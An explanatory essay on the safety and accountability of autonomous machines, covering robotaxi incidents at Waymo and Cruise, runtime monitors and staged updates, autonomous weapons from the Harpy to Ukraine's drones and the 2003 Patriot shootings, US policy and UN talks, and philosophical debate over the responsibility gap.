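Waymo began sending out the fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November, so the cars drove with the fault for at least four months after the crash. Waymo may have needed much of that time to find the cause and test a fix, but it could also have kept its cars away from junctions where it knew in advance that police would be directing traffic.

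### When pulling over causes the harm

When a driverless car can't continue driving, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over or stopping where it is. To choose between them, it needs accurate information about what has just happened, which it may not have.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to clear the lane after a side impact, so the robotaxi pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles per hour. These figures come from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, whose analysis Cruise published in January 2024. The woman survived with serious injuries.

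Pulling over would have been reasonable after a scrape with another car, because a vehicle that blocks a lane can cause a second crash. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on. The car instead acted on its classification of the crash without checking it.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. A stopped car can block a lane, as in the power cut. But there is a strong reason to keep a car still when it has hit something it can't identify, because a blocked lane is usually easier to put right than an injury to someone trapped underneath.

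This fault was also very rare. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A trial of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would take 500 days to cover 10 million miles. Engineers are more likely to find such a fault by testing the fallback on misleading crashes than by waiting for one on the road.

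### A simple controller that overrides a complex one

The Simplex design limits how much damage complicated software can do. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In this design, a complex controller does the work as well as it can, and nobody has to prove that it is always right. A simpler controller does less, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine gets into a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe.

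For the grocery robot, the simple controller could just brake. If the robot moves at speed v, takes time T to start braking and then slows at a rate b, it needs a distance of

d = vT + v²/2b

A robot moving at 1.8 metres a second, with a tenth of a second to react and braking at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 1 metre to stop. The complex planner may choose any path, but if an obstacle comes within a metre ahead, the monitor takes over and brakes. An update that ruined the planner would leave the robots slow and jerky, but they would still stop in time. Auto GCAS works on a similar principle in fighter aircraft, with the pilot in place of the planner.

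The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. On a wet pavement the robot might brake at half that rate and would then need 1.8 metres. If the distance sensor misses the obstacle, the monitor won't intervene. In the Cruise crash, a monitor would have needed to detect a person under the car.

A monitor that checks only distances would approve driving into an empty lane closed off by cones, because the lane contains nothing to hit. Engineers would have to add a rule forbidding closed lanes, and the monitor would then have to recognise closures, which was the difficult part of the original problem. Simplex works best for dangers that a monitor can detect from a few reliable measurements.

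Another approach is to have separate teams write the same complex program, in the hope that they make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, written independently by students at two universities. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Independent versions can still help, but a company can't work out the risk of all of them failing by multiplying their failure rates together.

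### Fences, stages and stop buttons

Geographic limits work without any improvement in the software. A car that never uses freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. The limits are most reliable when they exclude a whole type of road, as California's order does. Excluding individual hazards requires someone to know where they are, and roadworks, floods and police cordons change faster than maps are updated. Hogan asks what happens if police divert a robotaxi on to a highway where it isn't allowed to go.

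Regulators can also use such limits. California updated its rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026 and gave the DMV new enforcement tools, according to a background paper by the California State Assembly (2026). In November the DMV modified Waymo's permit but let its city service continue, whereas in 2023 it took all of Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

Staged updates send new software to a few robots first, so that a defect shows up before it reaches the rest. If a fault appears at a rate of r per robot per day, the chance of seeing it at least once in n robot-days is

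1 − e^(−rn)

If a fault appears once in every 1,000 robot-days, a week-long trial with 100 robots (700 robot-days) has a 50% chance of finding it. Raising the chance to 95% takes about a month with the same robots. The trial also has to include the right conditions, since a fault in handling school buses won't appear on a Sunday.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' computers without staging the release. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed. Many needed repair by hand, one at a time.

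Waymo released its software in stages but still didn't catch its school-bus fault in time. The release dated from 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first failure Waymo knows of came on 22 September. Waymo noticed it through its own monitoring, but took until 30 October to decide on an urgent fix. It also installed the fix in stages, from 5 to 17 November, and one of its cars received a citation on 14 November. Installing a fix in stages leaves some cars with the fault for longer, so a company may do better to restrict what those cars can do until they get the new software.

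A remote stop lets staff halt one robot or a whole fleet. It is too slow to help in a crash like Cruise's, where the car dragged the woman for only a few seconds, but it can prevent a cluster of similar incidents. If staff had learned immediately of the first wrong entry on 18 May, they could have barred other cars from that stretch of road.

The stop command also depends on the network. Engineers can make each robot stop when it loses contact for more than ten seconds, for example, but then a failed server halts the entire fleet. If the robots carry on without contact, nobody can stop them during an outage. Under VDA 5050's compromise, a disconnected robot drives only as far as its last released node. Attackers would value the stop command too, so an order to stop hundreds of vehicles could require approval from two people. Waiting for the second approval would give a fleet that is already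 doing harm more time to continue.

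## Weapons that complete an attack without an operator

A company can stop its robotaxis remotely while the network works, but a soldier flying an armed drone may lose the radio link seconds before impact. Some weapons can now complete the attack without that link. How much control the soldier gives up depends on which decisions the weapon takes over.

### The decisions in an attack

In any attack, someone or something has to search for a target, detect an object, identify it, select it, approve the attack, carry out the strike and, if circumstances change, abort.

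The table shows who makes each decision in four kinds of weapon. A loitering munition is a single-use drone that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into the target. Many have an operator who picks the target on a screen, but the one in the table, the Israeli Harpy, searches for radars by itself.

| Decision | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Harpy | Defensive system in automatic mode |
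|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person | Person | Weapon, in a chosen area | Weapon, within radar range |
| Detect | Person, by video | Person, by video | Weapon | Weapon |
| Identify | Person | Person | Weapon, from radar signals | Weapon, from speed and flight path |
| Select | Person | Person | Weapon | Weapon |
| Approve | Person, for one target | Person, for one target | Person, for any radar in the area | Person, for anything that fits the criteria |
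| Strike | Person steers | Weapon steers | Weapon steers | Weapon fires |
| Abort | Person, until impact | Person, until the link fails | Often nobody | Person, if there is time |

People approve the use of all four weapons, but what they approve differs greatly. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so its operator has to fire it at a known or likely radar and can check whether that radar stands among houses. A Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours, so its operator can judge only whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable.

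The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A Harpy meets that definition, but a drone with terminal guidance doesn't, because a person has already selected the target.

### Why operators lose these decisions

Jamming is the main reason in Ukraine. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that carries the operator's commands. With a clear line of sight and similar antennas, the ratio of noise to signal at the drone is

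J/S = (Pⱼ / Pₒ) × (dₒ / dⱼ)²

where Pⱼ and Pₒ are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and dⱼ and dₒ are their distances from the drone. Suppose the operator is 10 kilometres from the target and an equally powerful jammer stands beside it. When the drone is 1 kilometre from the target, the noise is 81 times as strong as the commands. At 100 metres it is about 9,800 times as strong. Some radios resist jamming by changing frequency rapidly, but the link is still most likely to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone also drops behind trees and buildings.

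With terminal guidance, the operator marks the target on the video while the link still works. The drone's computer then finds the marked object in each new picture and steers to bring it to the centre. At 30 metres a second, the last 500 metres take about 17 seconds. If the link has failed and an ambulance pulls up beside the target in that time, nobody can abort the attack. The software may also switch to a similar vehicle if smoke hides the first one. Some units instead use drones that trail an optical fibre. Jammers cannot block the fibre, so the operator keeps every decision, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag.

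Defensive systems take over decisions because operators have so little time to make them. A missile travelling at 700 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 29 seconds. If a ship's last defence is a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres, the gun has about two seconds to hit the missile, so the crew has to decide in advance what it may shoot at.

The third reason is that people can't keep up with large numbers of drones. A strike by one small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. One commander can't approve targets for hundreds of drones in time, a limit that the expert on the SESU simulations complained about.

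### What is documented in Ukraine

CSIS reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war, and that most of them still depend on a continuous link to an operator. Automatic target recognition and navigation aids are routine, but the evidence that drones find and choose targets by themselves is much weaker.

The strongest candidate is the V2U, a Russian drone. Ukraine's military intelligence service described captured examples in June 2025 and said they were designed to search for and select targets autonomously. A wreck can show that a drone carried a camera and a powerful computer, but not who chose the target on a particular flight. CSIS states that nobody has fielded a drone that handles the whole attack alone and that Russia has come closest, but later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The published evidence fits the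 first statement better.

Ukraine's security service said that operators remotely flew the drones that attacked Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, and that some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route using AI. This account comes from one of the combatants, and no outsider has confirmed how many drones continued this way.

Manufacturers mostly report deliveries. Auterion, a maker of drone software, announced in July 2025 that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. The number indicates demand but doesn't measure how often the kits hit the right target. Kateryna Bondar, a co-author of the CSIS paper, reported in an earlier 2025 study that such guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her figures came largely from people in Ukraine's drone sector, and nobody has published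 a controlled comparison.

Even campaigners for a ban said at the UN talks in November 2026 that drones able to strike targets independently had not been widely deployed, though they had appeared in some conflicts, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

### How much damage one error can do

Scharre argues for keeping a person in the loop because of what can happen after the first mistake. He uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before anyone corrects it. Damage potential depends on the size of the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the area the weapon can reach, how fast it attacks and how long people take to intervene.

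If a fault makes a weapon mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, a Harpy can hit only one of them, because each Harpy destroys itself when it attacks. The operator can then stop launching more but may be unable to recall those already in the air. A reusable drone with six missiles could hit six friendly radars. If the drone had to send a picture and wait for approval before each strike, a person might approve the first mistake but could refuse the next five.

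Scharre also warns that a common-mode failure would multiply the harm across a fleet. Suppose 50 drones fire 300 missiles in one operation. If people approve each shot, and each decision has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, they hit six wrong targets on average and very rarely more than 15. Now suppose the drones decide alone and make no mistakes, except that each operation has a 1% chance of a shared flaw that makes every shot wrong. The average falls to three, but in about one operation out of 100 they hit 300 wrong targets. An army that considered only the average would choose the autonomous drones. Scharre accepts that autonomous drones might fail less often, but argues that militaries must also plan for an operation in which they all fail.

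The argument depends on the person discovering the error in time. Scharre concedes that an operator may learn of a failure only after it happens. An operator who sees only a symbol labelled "enemy radar" has no independent evidence of what the target is, and could approve all six shots.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software classifies each object on the radar by features such as speed, height and path. In semi-automatic mode the crew must approve each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

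The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. A board of inquiry at the UK Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon like HARM that would have been heading for the battery's radar. The criteria for that class were very broad. The Tornado also didn't answer the battery's electronic identification query, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide and couldn't easily check with other units, because much of their communications equipment had not arrived. They fired, but according to the board, the software would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

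A day or two later, the pilot of an American F-16 found that a radar had locked on to his aircraft, and he fired a HARM at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Scharre's later book, *Army of None* (2018), describes the error. Patriot units were by then keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the screens showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in case the crew needed them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once, without an order to fire.

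The shootings support only part of Scharre's argument. Neither battery kept firing until its launchers were empty, and people stopped to investigate after each loss. But the approval step didn't prevent the loss of the Tornado, because the crew, under time pressure, showed automation bias and accepted the software's classification. The criteria that misclassified the jet were not unique to one battery, which fits his warning about shared flaws. The precaution introduced after the first shooting failed because of how it interacted with automatic mode.

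Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in a campaign with about 41,000 coalition sorties. A system that mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000 would still raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

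### Could machines escalate faster than commanders can follow?

Scharre writes that launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, so nobody would send one on patrol in peacetime. But a drone that can return to base could patrol a disputed border during a crisis. If it can also fire without approval, it may in effect decide whether to start hostilities. Even if the target is legitimate, the commander may not have intended to attack it that day.

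Whether the fighting then grows depends on r, the average number of shots that each shot provokes. One initial shot leads to rⁿ shots in the nth round of replies. Suppose a round takes five seconds and commanders need a minute to understand what is happening. If r is 2, the twelfth round, at the end of that minute, would contain 4,096 shots, unless ammunition ran out first. If r is 0.8, the exchange dies away after about five shots in total, however fast the machines are. The rules for returning fire therefore determine whether an exchange grows, and speed determines how far it can go before people intervene. Neither side knows the other's rules or can test them in advance.

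The usual comparison is with the stock market fall of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. An automatic five-second pause on a futures exchange helped halt the fall, and prices mostly recovered within the hour. Opposing armies have no shared exchange to impose a pause, and no one can reverse a missile strike.

There is little direct evidence that autonomous weapons cause unintended escalation, and no war is known to have started or spread this way. In a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation reported in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game with invented scenarios can show that this is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

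Unmanned weapons might also make restraint easier. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But he had several hours to reconsider, and an automatic counterattack would have removed that chance.

### The case for leaving the operator out

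Human operators make fatal mistakes too. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed a fighter was descending towards them. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, according to the US Navy's investigation, but the frightened crew misread the data.

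Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, used this case to argue that machines could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure. It also doesn't get tired or want revenge. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

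These are good reasons to doubt that human approval always protects civilians, but they don't establish that existing autonomous weapons do better. Arkin was describing what future machines might achieve, and no military has published a fair comparison of error rates between human and autonomous targeting. The Vincennes incident also suggests a middle course, in which software warns the crew that the aircraft is climbing and people still decide whether to fire. Scharre favours combining people and machines in this way wherever there is time.

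Precision doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, because a force that can find targets faster may attack more of them. Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that civilian deaths rose sharply in Gaza and Lebanon while Israel was using AI to track targets. The timing doesn't prove that the software caused the deaths, since the scale of the bombing and the rules on acceptable civilian harm also affect how many civilians die.

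In some situations, only an autonomous weapon can provide a defence. An article in War on the Rocks argues that American forces may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications. A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack would be useless there once its link failed.

### US Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

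That wording doesn't require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing when and where to launch a Harpy. War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Some types, however, need an extra review by senior officials before development and again before use. Systems that defend bases and ships under an operator's supervision are largely exempt from that review, so a Patriot in automatic mode is acceptable. Senator Ruben Gallego's letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026) lists other safeguards, including limits on where such weapons may operate and a way to terminate an attack.

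These rules are now under revision. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. News coverage from the autumn doesn't appear to mention a new text, but the Pentagon doesn't always announce such changes. It revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates each action (in the loop) to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (on the loop). A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, whose report NDTV carried, that the department's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously.

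Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims a Pentagon memo in January "apparently" dropped the requirement for human judgement. In June, the Associated Press still described the requirement as current. A bill the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed that month would write the requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed the bill, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by revising its own directive.

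CSIS argues that the update should cover software as well as munitions. A single program may combine sensor data and assign targets to hundreds of drones, which only fly where the program sends them. Reviewers who examined only the drones would miss how the software selects targets.

The Pentagon is preparing to use far more autonomous systems. In September 2026, Hegseth ordered a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Internal guidance set near-term deadlines for the command two months later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

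### The UN talks

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Whoever launches one must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, but people disagree about who is responsible when the weapon picks the wrong target. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

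The convention's review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed one. Members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The expert group that drafts it may recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), but members would not have to accept one.

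The positions were far apart:

- **The ICRC** wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on all others. A Harpy attacks radars, so it would probably face restrictions, not a ban.
- **About 100 states** wanted binding rules soon. In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly.
- **The United States** opposed a binding commitment. In earlier talks it resisted a requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life and preferred the wording of its own directive, according to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.
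- **Russia** also opposed binding rules, and its procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported.
- **Israel**, which makes the Harpy, took the same side as the United States and Russia.
- **Ukraine** was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), although it depends on drones more than almost any other country.
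- **China** proposed in a 2022 working paper to ban only weapons with a combination of extreme features, including that nobody could stop them once launched. Almost any weapon with a working off switch would escape such a ban.

InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former officers want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions this way, and no single state could veto either one. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

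## Who answers for a robot's decision

The laws of war bind whoever launches an autonomous weapon. A court trying a wrongful strike would still have to decide whom to blame, because the commander may not have chosen the target and the programmers may not have foreseen that the weapon would select it. The same problem arises when a delivery robot or a driverless car injures someone while no operator is steering.

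### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to have had the knowledge or control needed to be fairly held responsible. The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. The argument, with a third premise that later writers spelled out, has four steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
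2. Robots that learn sometimes act in ways that nobody controlled or could have foreseen.
3. A robot can't bear the blame itself.
4. Therefore some of the harm that robots do has no one to blame.

Matthias explains that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator answers for the result if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for it if the machine doesn't. Nobody can write such a manual for behaviour that a machine will learn later.

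One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve. Its manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but couldn't have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

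Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war crimes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. Neither the programmers nor the officer who sent it made that choice, and the programmers may have warned the buyer that it could choose wrongly. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act outside their commanders' control but can't be fully responsible for what they do. He holds that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, and concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

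Sparrow's conclusion is about future machines. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order takes responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place. A Harpy, which attacks any radar that matches its criteria, is much closer to artillery than to the aircraft he imagines.

### Replies to the argument

The second premise is weaker for today's driverless cars than for Matthias's lift, which kept learning while it carried passengers. Waymo's recall reports describe software releases, with their dates, that changed how the whole fleet behaved. Engineers can't work out everything a neural network will do by inspecting its weights, but they can test each release and decide whether to install it.

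A company can also foresee a type of accident without foreseeing each case. Cruise estimated that crashes like the one in which its car dragged a pedestrian happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have one every 2.5 to 25 weeks on average. Cruise made its estimate only after the crash, but a company that has such a figure and keeps its cars on the road knowingly accepts the risk.

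The philosopher Peter Königs takes a similar view, according to *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (Champagne, 2025). Königs holds that an engineer is still responsible when a car acts unpredictably, and should do more to foresee and limit the harm. Matthias had rejected statistical forecasts because, even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, any one of them could still make an error. But people already blame companies for exposing the public to excessive risk, even if nobody knew in advance who would get hurt. In the case of a robot, they would blame the company for deciding to release it.

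The remaining case is a company that took every reasonable precaution but whose robot still caused harm. Königs accepts that there may be a responsibility gap here but thinks it needn't worry anyone. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there is no gap, because some harms are nobody's fault. When someone does deserve blame, they argue, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the more serious question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

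Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is by definition a problem, just as a calamity that bothers nobody isn't a calamity. But he thinks that only a robot with something like free will would create a gap, and that nobody has built such a robot yet. If he is right, a driverless car that misreads a row of cones creates no gap.

Other writers argue that responsibility depends on arrangements between people. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) argues that who counts as responsible for a military robot depends on continuing negotiations among the people involved. Noorman and Johnson, in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots*, add that the debate often treats a robot's autonomy as a black box, even though people decide what it consists of.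 This is a useful correction, because a company can name, before anything goes wrong, the person who approves each software release. But a remote assistant could lose out in these negotiations, having much less bargaining power than a manufacturer.

Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. An officer who signed this "blank check" would have a strong reason to insist on more testing. The arrangement would work badly if the officer had no power to cancel the mission, because an army could then appoint someone just to take the blame.

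Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that accidents usually leave too many responsible people, not too few. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but he would wrong the parents if he dismissed the accident as bad luck. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, and it applies to a person who caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

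In a driverless vehicle crash, many people might meet both conditions, including software engineers, testers and the designers of the alerts. Kiener admits that having so many answerable people is difficult to deal with in practice. If 40 engineers each owe the family an explanation, the family may never get a useful one. A company could appoint one person with access to all the records to give the explanation.

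A victim can be compensated without anyone being blamed. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a court can order a company to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was careful. Society can also spread the cost through insurance or taxes, as he notes for accidents that are nobody's fault.

### Blaming the robot or the nearest person

People may blame a robot for its decisions whatever philosophers conclude. Hellström predicts that they will blame it more as its autonomous power, his measure of what it can do alone, increases. In a 1995 study that he cites, 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for mistakes such as giving patients too much radiation. In a 2006 experiment by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds, people blamed a delivery robot more for its errors when it decided by itself whether to continue than when it asked a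 person to confirm. People seemed to blame robots less when the robots explained their behaviour.

These studies measured opinions about fairly simple machines, and Hellström stresses that people's inclination to blame a robot doesn't justify blaming it. Many researchers fear that people will blame robots to escape responsibility, and Hellström suggests that designers use such experiments to find ways to discourage this.

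Blame can also fall on whichever person was closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct display of a critical water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had cut corners on valve tests and kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

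Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the attention they received hid the decisions of the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. She chose accidents in which this happened, so her cases show how it happens but not how often.

After the Überlingen midair collision, both the air traffic controller and his employer were blamed. In February 2004, a man whose wife and two children had died in the crash killed the controller who had been on duty. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at Skyguide, the controller's employer, of negligent homicide. In Arizona, by contrast, prosecutors charged the operator of the Uber test car but not the company.

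Remote assistants are exposed to blame for a robot's decisions. Kim and Hinds's result suggests that people will blame a robot less if it asks for confirmation before it acts. A company could therefore add a confirmation step that does little for safety but records that a named employee approved the manoeuvre.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is a way to test whether such an arrangement leaves people in charge. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions in a 2018 paper:

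- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A grocery robot that reliably brakes for pedestrians tracks its designers' reason for making it slow down, even if nobody is watching.

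In the Austin school-bus case, the Waymo car was free to reject the remote assistant's wrong answer about whether the bus's signals were active. The table applies both conditions to that case and two variations.

| What happens | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly answers "No" and the car passes the bus | Fails, because the car doesn't respond to the children's safety | Weak for the assistant, stronger for whoever set the rule for using answers |
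| The assistant rightly answers "Yes", but the car rejects this and passes | Fails, and the car also overrides a person who had the right reason | Leads to whoever let the car reject warnings |
| The assistant wrongly answers "No", but the car rejects this and waits | Holds, despite the assistant's mistake | Leads to whoever designed the check |

Letting the car reject advice can therefore improve tracking or damage it. One solution is to let the car reject permission to go but require it to obey a warning to stop.

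The assistant only weakly meets the tracing condition, having seen the scene only briefly and perhaps not knowing how much weight the software gives the assistant's answer. An engineer who set that weight understands the system far better but doesn't know the particular street. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only one suitable person, who needn't be the nearest. A moral crumple zone forms when people blame someone who was nearby but didn't meet the condition.

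The two conditions don't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or how much the responsible person must understand. A company could claim to meet the tracing condition by pointing to an executive who had read a summary of the system. The conditions are more useful for finding weak points in a design than for certifying that people control it.

### Who pays, and what they must prove

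Lawmakers name a company or insurer in advance to answer for a robot's decision, and they specify what a claimant or regulator has to show. They have mostly avoided the question of whether anyone deserves blame.

| Law | Applies from | Who pays or faces action | What someone must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with a 2018 act on insurance | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | The insurer pays the victim, and regulators can fine the company behind the car | For compensation, that the car was driving itself and caused the accident |
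| California's notices to driverless cars | 1 July 2026 | The manufacturer answers to the DMV | That the car broke a traffic law |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Usually the manufacturer | A defect, damage and a causal link |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer, under national penalties | That the machine fails a safety requirement |
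| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Mainly the provider of a high-risk AI system | That people can't effectively oversee it |

**United Kingdom.** Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every approved self-driving car must have a company, called an authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives itself. A person in the driving seat doesn't commit an offence because of how the car drives itself. If the car asks them to take over, they become responsible for the driving after a transition period. Drivers can need more than half a minute to steer steadily again, so a short transition period could make the person a moral crumple zone, blamed for a crash they had little chance to prevent. A car designed to travel without anyone in the driving seat needs a licensed operator.

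An injured pedestrian can claim from the car's insurer without proving that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, and senior managers can face prosecution. This holds people responsible for what they tell the regulator, which they clearly control.

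In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because it had no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice itself carries no fine, but the DMV can use it as a record when deciding whether to restrict a permit, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Losing access to a road network probably matters more to a large company than a traffic fine, but the DMV has to notice a pattern first.

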